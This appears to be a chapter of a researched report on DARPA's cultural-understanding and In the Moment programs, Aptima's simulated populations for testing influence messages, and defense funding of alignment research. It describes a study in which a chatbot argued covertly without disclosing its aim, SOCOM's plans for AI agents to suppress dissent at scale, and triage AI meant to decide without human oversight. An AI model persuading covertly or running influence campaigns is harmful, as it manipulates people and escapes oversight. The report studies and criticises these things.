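The norm discovery test used both known and hidden norms. Teams received definitions and examples of the known norms in advance. The hidden norms were also present in the data, but the organizers revealed them only after the test. Each team then matched its own discoveries to the hidden list, and unmatched discoveries did not lower its score. This rule makes sense when nobody has a complete list of a culture's norms, but it also means a system could propose many false norms without penalty.

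For norm discovery, the main measure in the final evaluation was precision, the share of a system's detections that are correct. Another measure, recall, is the share of real instances that the system finds. In an example from Tong, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program Open Evaluation*, a system marks two passages as requests, but only one is. Its precision is 0.5, and its recall is 1 because it missed no real request. A system that reports only the most obvious cases can score high on precision while missing most of the others.

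The ten norms in that open evaluation, which used Mandarin videos from the internet, were apologizing, criticizing, greeting, making a request, persuading, thanking, taking leave, expressing admiration, closing a deal and refusing a request. These are situations with rules of conduct, and none is a political belief. A system that recognizes a badly made apology can help a soldier with manners, but it cannot estimate how many villagers support the government. Scoring was even easier in the program's first phase, because *Phase 1 Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program* (Fiscus, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did not yet test whether systems could tell when someone followed a norm and when someone broke it.

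### How NormSage finds a norm

NormSage (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022), which DARPA funded through CCU, extracts norms from transcripts. It divides each transcript into five-line pieces and gives each piece to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with a question about the norms involved. The prompt can include background on the speakers, such as a summary of the television show they came from. GPT-3 then generates candidate norms, each written as an English sentence.

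The same model then checked each candidate twice. It first answered yes or no to whether the sentence was a correct or acceptable social norm. NormSage turned the probabilities of the two answers into a confidence score and discarded any norm that scored below 0.7. The model next decided whether the conversation entailed the norm, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. If *e*, *c* and *i* are the probabilities of those three answers, the relevance score is

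*g* = (*e* + *c*) / (*e* + *c* + *i*),

and NormSage discarded norms that scored below 0.6. Suppose the model gives 0.1 to entailment, 0.6 to contradiction and 0.3 to irrelevance. The score is then 0.7 and the norm stays. Contradiction counts as much as entailment because people reveal a rule by breaking it as well as by following it. In a scene from the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr. Khan interrupts an apologetic manager and demands to see someone more senior. The model marked the scene as contradicting the norm that one should listen to others and let them speak. In a last step, NormSage removed norms that closely resembled ones it already had.

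NormSage collected more than 20,500 norms, about 1,250 of them specific to one culture. For a sample of 100 dialogues, human raters ranked the full system's norms among the best 70 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for norms from GPT-3 without the added structure and checks. NormSage correctly judged whether a norm was followed, broken or irrelevant in 80 percent of cases when it had information about who was speaking, and in 68 percent without it.

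GPT-3 was less impressive at checking whether norms were correct, with 81 percent accuracy on a set in which half were wrong. A much smaller model reached 82 percent. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tended to label its own sentences correct.

To test the culture-specific norms, the researchers hid the name of the culture and asked people familiar with both cultures in a pair to guess which norm belonged to which. They were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. But a rater could identify a Pakistani norm just as easily from common stereotypes as from knowledge of how Pakistanis live. Stereotypes are a real risk here because some of the norms came from comedy scripts. NormSage extracted from *Citizen Khan* the norm that Pakistani couples may not meet before their wedding day, and from an American sitcom the norm that people in Taiwan eat a heavier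 lunch. By Cristina Bicchieri's definition, the second is a habit, not a social norm. Most of the Chinese-language material was better because it consisted of text messages, phone calls and online videos. Fung and colleagues warn that some of the norms may be stereotypes and want experts to review what the system finds, but a soldier using it on a phone in a village would not have an expert to ask.

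### Advice during a negotiation

CCU's dialogue assistant was meant to use such findings while two people talked. *SADAS* (2024) describes an assistant for conversations in two languages. The assistant identifies which kind of norm applies, decides whether the speaker has broken it and judges how serious the effect will be. It then suggests a better sentence and explains the change. Researchers need examples of corrected mistakes to test such systems, and DARPA sponsored a benchmark for this purpose, *RENOVI* (2024).

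DARPA wanted the assistant to fit on a laptop by the middle of the program and on a smartphone by the end, and to work without an internet connection. Wearable sensors such as smart glasses would give it video and audio of both speakers. The other speaker, though aware of talking to a soldier, might not know that software was analyzing their face.

A university research center tested the assistant by recruiting people to act out negotiations under three conditions. One group had a human cultural interpreter, another had the assistant and machine translation, and the third had only machine translation. The solicitation called for about ten scenarios per language and about three people in each role. The test is small, but its design is sound because it compares the assistant with what a soldier would otherwise have. The Army never made such a comparison for the Human Terrain System. NIST's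 plans describe the tests but do not include the scores, so they do not show how close the assistant came to a human interpreter.

Observers judged success by how much of the task the pair completed, and participants filled in a questionnaire. If the task is to agree on where to dig a well, advice that reduces misunderstandings helps both sides. But if a soldier wants a villager to name a neighbor, the same advice could make it harder for the villager to refuse. The list of norms included both persuading someone and refusing a request, and software that recognizes a polite refusal can help a soldier respect it or get around it.

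### Populations made of software agents

Aptima, a Massachusetts company that does research for the Defense Department, models many people at once. In *Compound AI for Decision Advantage*, Volkova, Cassani and colleagues (2025) describe Aptima's simulated populations, which they developed under a DARPA effort called Building Resilient Information Ecosystems (BRIES). The agents in these populations begin as invented people, whereas Simulmatics built its voter types from real Americans' poll answers.

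Aptima gives each agent scores on five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. It draws the scores from a bell curve and correlates them as large personality studies suggest, so that an extraverted agent is also likely to be open to new experience. The scores affect which habits of faulty thinking the agent receives, such as catastrophizing or jumping to conclusions. Aptima also adds an age, a profession, an education and an income level. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then writes all this up as a profile.

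The agents then read a message in a discussion thread like those on Reddit. Each agent looks up related memories, decides whether to vote or reply, and stores its simulated thoughts and feelings. When the thread ends, it answers interview questions about whether it believed the message and would share it.

Volkova and colleagues ran 1,800 trials with press releases from two defense agencies. Some agents saw the original text, while others saw a version that another agent had manipulated with loaded language or false appeals to authority. Some of the manipulated versions carried a disclaimer. For each outcome, the researchers estimated an average treatment effect, which is the average with a given feature minus the average without it. Disclaimers reduced the agents' belief in the content. Catastrophizing raised a measure of commenting by 61 and jumping to conclusions raised it by 124, although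 both lowered belief.

The researchers describe these last results as 60- to 120-fold increases in engagement. This appears to be a mistake, because a treatment effect is a difference between two averages, not a ratio. A second analysis in the same paper gives jumping to conclusions a negative weight for engagement, about −10.6. A planner would therefore expect more comments from people who jump to conclusions if they relied on the first analysis, but fewer if they relied on the second.

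Using these numbers to predict human behavior has a more basic problem. If researchers tell a language model to act like someone who catastrophizes, the simulation will show how the model portrays such a person. The experiment could not show whether real people with that habit behave the same way, because no person read the posts.

### Tuning agents on what a community accepts

A year later, Volkova's *Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment* described a fuller system with five stages. Aptima first tunes the agents on social media posts or survey data from the population it wants to imitate. Software then writes messages to suit a planner's goals and audience. The agents read the messages while other agents attack or defend them. Assessment tools measure the response, and the last stage tracks changes in opinion, emotion and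 the message's spread so the planner can revise the message and try again.

Volkova writes that ordinary tuning teaches a model "how communities talk but not what they value". Her remedy is a method called MAPLE, which learns from the posts that a community tolerates or rewards. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, explain how it works. They turn each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. To score a new reply *x*, they find the *k* past conversations most like the current one, usually 150, and compare *x* with the reply *x*ⱼ that the community accepted in each:

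*d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ⱼ)

The function *K* is close to 1 when two replies are alike and close to 0 when they are not, so a reply that resembles many accepted ones gets a high score. The researchers then pair high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones and train a language model to prefer the former, so they don't have to ask the community anything.

The researchers checked the method's scores against votes on Reddit, which show which of two replies members preferred. The method picked the more popular reply in 57 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the forum. Guessing would be right half the time, and a model trained on people's recorded preferences was right in 65 to 80 percent of cases. The method was less accurate where members were divided than where they agreed strongly. This is a serious weakness for modeling public opinion, because people planning influence operations will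 usually care most about the questions on which people disagree.

Gerard and Volkova also applied the method to communities for which they had no recorded preferences. Some were support groups for people with eating disorders. For another, they drew on 8.3 million posts about war on VK, a Russian social network. On the Russian data, three commercial language models judged the model tuned with this method better than an ordinarily tuned one in 55 percent of comparisons. Experts had first rated a smaller sample to check that the language models' judgments agreed with theirs.

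The two researchers warn that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", because moderators, platform design and unequal power all shape what stays online. In wartime Russia the law also shapes it, since people have gone to prison for criticizing the army. A model trained on what stays up on VK will learn what Russians can safely post, which may differ a lot from what they think. This may even help predict public behavior, but it could badly mislead a planner who wants to know people's private opinions.

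### Do the agents answer as real people would?

Aptima's evidence that its agents resemble real populations is about how the agents write. Volkova reports that, on a map that places similar texts close together, the method moved synthetic posts about the war in Ukraine closer to real ones from Telegram, X and VK. The earlier paper compared simulated and human messages for rescue teams. Agents playing transporters wrote much like the human players, but agents playing engineers were easy to tell apart from humans.

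Similar wording is weak evidence of similar opinions. An agent could write exactly like a Taiwanese voter and still give a poor estimate of how many Taiwanese voters would accept a concession to Beijing. Volkova has extended the system to the Philippines, China and Taiwan for the US military command in the Indo-Pacific. She says the agents' responses reflect "locally grounded values", but gives no comparison with survey answers from any of the three.

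Dey and colleagues also compared models with real survey results, for five countries including India and Brazil. Their country models came closer to the survey results than the best rival method, which suggests that training a model on local people's choices helps. But users cannot tell from an average improvement how large the remaining errors are for India or Brazil, let alone for one region or class within either country.

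Errors may be larger outside the West. Fung and colleagues point out that earlier collections of norms came mostly from Reddit and centered on the United States. A language model trained mainly on American views may fill gaps in a Filipino profile with American assumptions. Tuning the model on local posts helps only with people who post. Farmers who rarely go online will be missing from the data, as the residents of Viet Cong hamlets were missing from the interviews that Simulmatics ran in Vietnam.

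Aptima could test its agents by giving them questions from a recent survey of Taiwan or the Philippines that was not in the underlying models' training data. It would need to compare the full spread of the agents' answers with the survey's within each age group and region, because the overall average can match even when the answers for individual groups are wrong. A test for China would be harder to interpret, since people there may also give guarded answers to human interviewers.

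### From negotiation to influence

Sponsors and builders name many uses for this technology. DARPA wanted CCU to help with negotiation, training and planning as well as information support operations. Volkova and colleagues propose that practitioners first "war-game messaging campaigns" on simulated people, and say their results are useful for both offensive and defensive information operations. They acknowledge that adversaries could exploit the same habits of thought that the simulated people display. In the 2026 abstract, Volkova also lists diplomatic signals, military posturing and economic coercion.

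Some of these uses could prevent harm. A planner might learn from a simulation that a threat would anger an audience instead of deterring it, or find a warning that helps people resist a foreign disinformation campaign. Testing a bad idea in a simulation also harms nobody. But these benefits depend on the agents responding as the real population would, and an unreliable simulation may be worse than none if it makes a planner confident about people's views without anyone having asked them.

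US Special Operations Command has been more direct about its aims. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025), published in The Intercept that August, quotes a document listing technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted teams of AI agents with specialized roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". It hoped to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". It complained that the internet moves too fast for military staff to keep up, and wrote that with such a program it could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

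A spokesman, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI require human oversight and decision-making, and that the command's online operations do not target the American public. Law and Pentagon policy generally forbid such targeting, although a message posted for foreigners can easily reach Americans. Lessard did not address the foreign audiences, whose dissenting arguments the command wanted to suppress. The system was bought because people are too slow, so it is hard to see how a person could review every message.

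The document lists what the command wanted, not what it had, and it doesn't connect the command to Aptima or CCU. But a system that argues with foreign audiences in real time would need some model of what they believe and how they talk, and DARPA has been paying contractors to build such models.

### How far AI can move opinion

Evidence on how well AI propaganda works has been mixed. Biddle cites a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* which found that language models could write text nearly as persuasive to Americans as real covert foreign propaganda. He also cites a May 2024 report in which OpenAI described Iranian, Chinese and Russian influence campaigns that had used its tools without much success. Both findings can be true, because text can match existing propaganda and still persuade few people if that propaganda was never very effective or never reached many readers.

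*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) later measured the effect of covert persuasion in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

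This is good evidence against the fear that an AI system can change what people think by slipping arguments into everyday use. But it does not prove that secrecy itself makes arguments weaker, because people in the two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. Loyalty in a war also differs from an economic policy, because people may have stronger feelings about it or more to fear.

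The large effect of open conversation should interest a military sponsor more than the small covert one. It suggests that an army with a good case could make it under its own name, which would also let the audience judge the source. Special Operations Command instead asked for the ability to answer and suppress other people's arguments at scale. Even a one-point shift could matter if such an operation reached millions of people on a closely divided question.

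The small covert effect also means that simulated populations would have to be very accurate to help a planner choose between messages. If a whole campaign moves opinion by about a point, a good message and a slightly better one will usually differ by a fraction of a point, and the agents would need to predict opinion to within that fraction. The tests that Volkova and her colleagues describe measure how agents write and react to one another, but not how closely their opinions match those of real people.

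## How does DARPA fit AI to a decision-maker's values?

DARPA's In the Moment program (ITM) builds AI systems that choose as a particular trusted expert would. DARPA announced it in March 2022 and began with military medics, who often have to decide which casualty to treat first. ITM measures the priorities of the people who might one day hand decisions to the software, while DARPA's Computational Cultural Understanding program looked for norms in foreign conversations. In 85 percent of choices in one ITM test, military medical staff preferred an AI that shared their priorities. But the published evaluations measure trust, not whether more patients would survive, and patients have no say in which values the AI applies.

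### Cases where experts disagree

Engineers usually test AI systems against correct answers, but Matt Turek, ITM's first manager, wanted a test for decisions on which good experts disagree. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) traces the idea to medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends on a scan, so engineers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. In ITM, experts and algorithms work through the same difficult cases, and researchers compare the algorithms' choices with the experts'.

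The analogy to outlining organs on scans is imperfect. An organ has an edge even when the scan is blurred, so the experts' outlines are evidence of where that edge is. But if one medic treats comrades first and another treats the most badly wounded first, their choices show only that they disagree.

DARPA also wanted to know whether people would delegate decisions more readily to an algorithm fitted to them personally. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision. He suggests that engineers could encode a person's expertise, risk tolerance, rule following and values in the algorithm.

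DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names the teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how experts decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and CACI International runs the evaluation. Ethical and legal advice comes from a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security and from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that works mainly for the government. Their staff advise the other teams throughout, help develop Pentagon policy and explain the program to outside policy experts. DARPA's descriptions do not mention the advisers having any power to stop an experiment. The advisers know the military well enough to spot practical problems, but they depend on defense work. Advisers from both institutions appear in DARPA's podcast episode *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024),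 alongside Patrick Shafto, who now manages ITM.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

ITM calls the traits it measures key decision-maker attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, written for companies applying to do related research, describes an attribute as something besides competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. DARPA has no fixed list of attributes but wants ones that are "predictive of trust".

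The Raytheon team planned to find attributes by interviewing medical professionals and first responders about hard choices, according to Seawaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values*. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, drew on interviews with triage experts and on earlier psychology to select six attributes:

- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules even when an exception might help
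- fairness, or valuing no patient more because of group membership or past actions
- risk aversion, or preferring a predictable outcome
- continuing care, or staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones
- moral desert, or favoring patients who have behaved well
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good for the group

Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 triage scenarios in which each choice expressed a high or low level of an attribute. Other ITM researchers tried different lists of attributes, and the evaluation team later settled on four. McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe these in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* as merit focus, which resembles moral desert; affiliation focus, or favoring one's own unit; concern for personal safety; and a preference for searching for more casualties over staying with the current ones.

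Researchers can't observe such a trait directly, so they infer it from people's choices. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Soar Technology did this. A medic works through a story set on a battlefield and answers questions called probes. In one probe, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. The choice shows how much the medic prioritizes saving as many lives as possible.

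An accurate profile would have taken 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. The researchers asked far fewer and used a statistical method, kernel density estimation, to fill the gaps. The method replaces each observed choice with a small bump on a scale and adds the bumps into a smooth curve, which shows the medic's typical choices and how much they vary. But with about a dozen observations, the curve's shape depends a good deal on how wide the researchers make the bumps, and Cohn and colleagues concluded that they had too few observations.

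### Steering the algorithm

Hu and colleagues steered language models with written instructions. To make a model act fairly, they defined fairness in the prompt and described how a very fair person would decide. They also asked the model the same question five times with the high-fairness instruction and five times with a low-fairness one. An answer gained a vote each time it appeared under the high-fairness instruction and lost one each time it appeared under the low-fairness instruction.

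Without steering, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was as likely to choose the high option as the low one. With the instructions and the voting, it matched high targets 83.0 percent of the time and low targets 86.4 percent. Falcon, another model, scored below 50 percent on both. The scenarios were easy in one respect, because they were written to make the link between each choice and its attribute obvious to a human reader.

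In Kitware's later method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model scores every option on each attribute from 0 to 1, after seeing five similar cases with their scores. The model writes a reason before each score. A simple formula, rather than the model, then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target, the profile of the person the AI should imitate.

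The numbers in this example are invented. A medic must choose which of two casualties to treat first, and the target describes the medic's merit focus. Option A is to treat the soldier who was hurt while rescuing others, and option B is to treat the one who caused the accident.

| Option | Score on merit focus | Gap from a target of 0.7 | Gap from a target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: treat the rescuer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
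| B: treat the person at fault | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If a medic's target is 0.7, the AI treats the rescuer, because the target is closer to the rescuer's score of 0.9 than to the 0.4 of the person at fault. If the target is 0.5, the AI treats the person at fault. The decision flips at 0.65, halfway between the two scores. A small error in measuring a medic's target can therefore change who gets treated, so the shortage of probes is a serious problem.

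When there are several attributes, the formula combines the gaps into one distance:

*d* = √ Σ (*s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

Here *s*ᵢ is the option's score on attribute *i* and *t*ᵢ is the target. The AI chooses the option with the smallest *d*.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on two civilian datasets. One contains moral questions from Reddit, with chatbot answers that people had labelled for values such as care, loyalty and authority. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method chose the answer closest to the target 58.9 percent of the time. On the other, which covers qualities such as helpfulness and length, it reached 68.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. It beat the rival methods, but its accuracy was far below the figures Hu and colleagues reported, probably because the labels were subtler and many targets combined several attributes. Using a larger model improved accuracy a lot for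 helpfulness but barely for moral values.

Parallax's system instead looks for earlier triage decisions that involved similar patients and a decision-maker with a similar profile, then adapts them to the new case.

### How the program scores a match

The distance in the illustration compares one option with one target. To measure how well an AI matches a person overall, Cohn and colleagues compare two whole curves, one for the person's choices and one for the AI's. They use a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

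*J* = ½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*)

*P* is the person's curve, *Q* is the AI's, and *M* is the average of the two. *D* measures how badly *M* would predict choices drawn from *P* or *Q*. Measured in bits, the usual unit of information, *J* ranges from 0 if the curves are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

If one medic always makes choices that score 0.5, and another makes half of them at 0 and half at 1, both average 0.5. A single-number target would treat them as the same person, even though the curves of their scores are completely different. Cohn and colleagues switched to curves after an internal trial in which single-number targets gave alignment scores of only 0.3 to 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, even for decisions written to match perfectly.

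Curves also lose information, because they show how often a person makes each kind of choice but not in which cases. Suppose a medic favors the larger group of casualties in the first three cases and the most badly injured person in the next three. An AI that did the reverse would have the same curve but make the opposite choice in every case. The team's later method reduces this problem by comparing each choice with a reference group's choices in the same case.

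An AI that agrees with a medic in every test case might still not apply the same values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models apply different organizations' decision policies. It reports that in one domain the models' outputs were about equally accurate, although the models followed the intended process to very different degrees. An AI could therefore match the medic in the test cases and decide differently in a new one.

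### Do people delegate to it?

The early evidence was weak. Cohn and colleagues first studied ten people, some without medical training, and found distinguishable styles in their choices. Next, 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics reviewed the choices of anonymous decision-makers without knowing that some were AI. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute tested: saving the most lives or favoring patients likely to recover a good quality of life.

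For the next study, the team clarified the scenarios and added a score for the severity of each casualty's injuries. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation when the value was saving the most lives, but not when it was quality of life. When the researchers recalculated alignment with the reference-group method, it predicted trust and delegation for both values. The new method may well be better, but it needs a test on new participants because the researchers developed it after seeing the disappointing result and applied it to the same data.

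*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Alignment multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If alignment made no difference, chance would produce an effect that large about 2 percent of the time. Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's choices, which helped mostly when the participants already agreed with the AI. The researchers concluded that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it.

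McVay and colleagues provide the best military evidence. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant's own choices determined which AI decision-makers they saw. Alignment correlated with trust ratings at 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between an aligned AI and a baseline AI that ignored their profile, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

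The two results are compatible, because people can clearly prefer one system to another without trusting either very much. The forced choice did not let participants keep the decision themselves. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the program's second phase aims to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. McVay and colleagues' result supports only the claim about preference.

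British researchers have since borrowed the method. In October 2025, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton, first at a desk and then in virtual reality. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), the medics judged whether they would delegate to another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl was still analyzing the results when it published this account.

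Hiding the AI is a sound way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, and telling people afterwards is normal in psychology experiments. But a medic in the field would know they were dealing with an AI. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and other research in which people delegated more readily to a machine because it had no interests of its own. In the next test, medics should know from the start that they are dealing with an AI and have the option to make the decision themselves.

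### Defense money in civilian alignment research

ITM has also funded research with no obvious military purpose. One example is pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI serve people whose values differ, instead of training it toward an average of everyone's preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), which set out the agenda for this work, lists DARPA's ITM program among its funders, along with the Office of Naval Research, the Allen Institute for AI and the Institute for Humane Studies. It cites the same DARPA contract number as Kitware's papers, which suggests that the ITM money came through Kitware's share of the program.

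Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. An AI can present a range of reasonable answers, reproduce the spread of views in a population, or adopt one chosen perspective when told to. ITM needs an AI that can adopt a chosen perspective to imitate a particular medic, and a simulated population needs one that can reproduce the spread of views. Both abilities also have civilian uses, such as a chatbot that respects its user's religion.

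Kitware counts 60 ITM-related publications by its staff and university partners, including nine at a leading language-processing conference and five at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. That is a large output for one program, but the count doesn't show what share of the field DARPA pays for. Papers without defense funding are easy to find. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) names no funder in its acknowledgments, although it cites Adams and colleagues' work.

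The methods have also spread. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) adapts the program's triage techniques to choosing an insurance plan. *DecisionFlow* (2025) presents a general method for getting language models to make principled decisions and tests it with the triage attributes. Some of its prompts still describe a "military medical triage scenario".

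Civilian funders also pay for military AI. UK Research and Innovation and one of its research councils fund a university project to build a drone that helps frontline medics decide whom to treat, according to *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a funder's name who will use the results. Funding acknowledgments still matter because they let readers ask what the sponsor wanted.

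### The case for writing values down

The military is likely to use AI for urgent decisions whether or not anyone measures the AI's values, and an AI given no target values still favors some values over others. Adams and colleagues found that unsteered models leaned toward answers that scored high on the listed morals. Setting target values at least requires someone to state which priorities the system should follow.

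Kitware argues that its design also leaves a record people can inspect. If a casualty dies after the AI treated someone else first, an investigator could look up the target, each option's scores and the model's explanation for them, whereas a medic questioned months later could offer only a memory. The company has published its code, so outsiders can check the formula. This is an advantage over a model that outputs only a decision, and it would make it harder for a commander to blame the machine for priorities a person had set.

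The written reasons deserve less confidence than the numbers. Hu and colleagues picked the displayed reason at random from those that accompanied the winning answer, and acknowledged that explanations from language models have known problems. People may also not read the explanations. In an earlier triage experiment, reported in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts answered a questionnaire about their values, and an AI used their answers to divide patients between itself and them. All the experts trusted the AI. Two said reviewing its explanations took too long, and they left patients with the AI without reading them.

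Accountability also depends on whether a person can intervene. Turek expected the research to support both full automation and systems that a human could override. Smith and colleagues quote the program's aim as developing algorithms that take on "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which no human oversees, and Kitware describes the second phase in the same terms. Without human oversight, a good record would help an investigator after a death, but nobody could have stepped in to prevent it.

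### Matching values and acting rightly

An AI that faithfully copies a medic's decisions also reproduces the medic's prejudices. *ALIGN* (2025), which demonstrates steering models with prompts, includes a scenario in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more seriously. An unsteered model treats the thief first, while a model steered toward moral desert first treats the other person, on the grounds of greater "moral merit". The steering worked as intended, but many doctors would call the decision wrong.

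Favoring comrades could also be illegal in war. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for the wounded. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy breaks that rule, and so does an AI that imitates the medic. Dstl describes its test of affiliation as a choice between people with comparable injuries, where medical urgency doesn't determine who should be treated first. But a profile measured in such cases could still change a decision where the injuries differ.

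Cohn and colleagues warn that an AI fitted to someone who cares strongly about quality of life might neglect patients with severe disabilities, and they want military doctrine to limit how far the AI can follow an individual's values. This remedy is sensible, and the Kitware method could apply it by removing forbidden options before comparing the rest. Medics might then trust the AI less, because it would sometimes rule out the choice they would have made.

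This shows a problem with using trust to measure success. DARPA looks for attributes that predict trust, and a shared bias can predict it as well as a shared virtue can. People also trust AI systems that are wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reported that physicians relied on one system's incorrect outputs at a rate of 23.9 percent, though that system led to fewer misplaced judgments than the one it was compared with. Triage often has no single right answer, but some answers are plainly bad, and an evaluation could count how often alignment leads to them.

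The stakes would rise if the method moved beyond medicine. The second phase already includes cybersecurity, where the AI has to weigh keeping data secret against keeping a network running. Cohn and colleagues also suggest applying their approach to rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force. A commander's tolerance for civilian deaths could then be an attribute for an AI to match. Adams and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that malicious users could align models with harmful aims, but a legitimate user with bad priorities could do the same.

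### The missing patients

ITM asks medics about delegation, but patients are the ones who entrust themselves to someone else. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on medical AI, describes trust in health care as a patient's decision to delegate while vulnerable. An unconscious soldier has not chosen the medic, let alone an AI fitted to that medic's views on merit.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents that could speak for patients, notes that under current policy in ordinary medicine, a proxy for a patient who cannot speak should follow the patient's wishes. It adds that human proxies often override those wishes under stress. In ITM, the AI is instead supposed to follow the wishes of the person giving treatment.

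Defenders can point out that patients' wishes cannot settle the order of treatment during an emergency, because two people who need the same surgeon would each probably prefer to go first. Medics also have training and legal duties that patients lack. But the military could ask service members beforehand which triage rules they would accept without knowing whether they would be the medic or the casualty, and use their answers to limit the targets. McVay and colleagues list a related idea, support for patient advocates, among the technology's possible uses. Enemy soldiers and local civilians would be much harder to consult, and they have the most to lose from an AI that favors a medic's own unit.

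## Does defense money change what researchers study?

DARPA's In the Moment program paid for papers on pluralistic alignment that a civilian laboratory might have written without defense money, so it is hard to tell what difference the sponsor made. Critics of defense funding make three separate claims: that sponsors dictate what researchers find, steer which questions they ask, and shape who stays in a field. There is little evidence that sponsors dictate findings in university research, and much better evidence that they steer questions. Defense money has clearly drawn people into some fields, but nobody seems to have counted the people it drove out.

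### Do sponsors dictate findings?

The linguist Noam Chomsky worked for decades at MIT, which took a great deal of military money. In a 2016 conversation quoted by the blog Science and Revolution, he said that "the military didn't care what you were doing". He thought the Pentagon was mainly a way to pass taxpayers' money to new high-tech industries. Chomsky is a fierce critic of American foreign policy and had no reason to flatter the Pentagon, but he was speaking from his own experience, and other laboratories may have had a different one.

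A recent case suggests the same thing. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that Pentagon funding draws AI researchers into American militarism. In the acknowledgments, Gururaja discloses that military money partly supports his work, though not that study. Criticizing a sponsor so openly would be risky if it punished unwelcome conclusions.

Sponsors can influence policy by choosing which research results to use, without altering them. McNamara did this when he gave RAND's interview project in Vietnam more money after its new leader reported that bombing was working. In her history of RAND's work in the war, quoted in Rohde's Stimson Center essay, Mai Elliott concludes that its most influential research "reinforced what policymakers were already inclined to do". Researchers who see which findings bring in more money may lean toward similar findings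 without being told to.

### Mutual orientation

The historian Paul Edwards uses the term "mutual orientation" for a relationship in which scholars and sponsors each adapt to what the other wants, without anyone giving orders. He described a famous case in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture he gave with two veterans of the project he discussed.

In 1944 the Navy asked MIT for a machine to control a flight simulator. Jay Forrester, the graduate student in charge, came to believe that only a digital computer could respond to a pilot fast enough. His computer, Whirlwind, eventually cost about $5 million, when other computer projects typically cost $100,000 to $500,000. For fiscal 1949, MIT asked the Office of Naval Research for $1.5 million, about 80 percent of the office's mathematics budget. The Navy was losing interest, so Forrester looked for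 new sponsors and new reasons to build the machine. His group drew up a fifteen-year plan for military computing, from missile guidance to air traffic control, at a projected cost of $2 billion.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Air Force came under public pressure to defend American cities. Another MIT professor chose Whirlwind as the basis for SAGE, a network of computers that tracked aircraft by radar and guided interceptors toward them. Many senior officers resisted because their strategy was to destroy enemy bombers before they took off. The engineers taught the Air Force what computers could do. Forrester had also considered civilian uses, such as insurance calculations, but Air Force money directed the engineers toward air defense.

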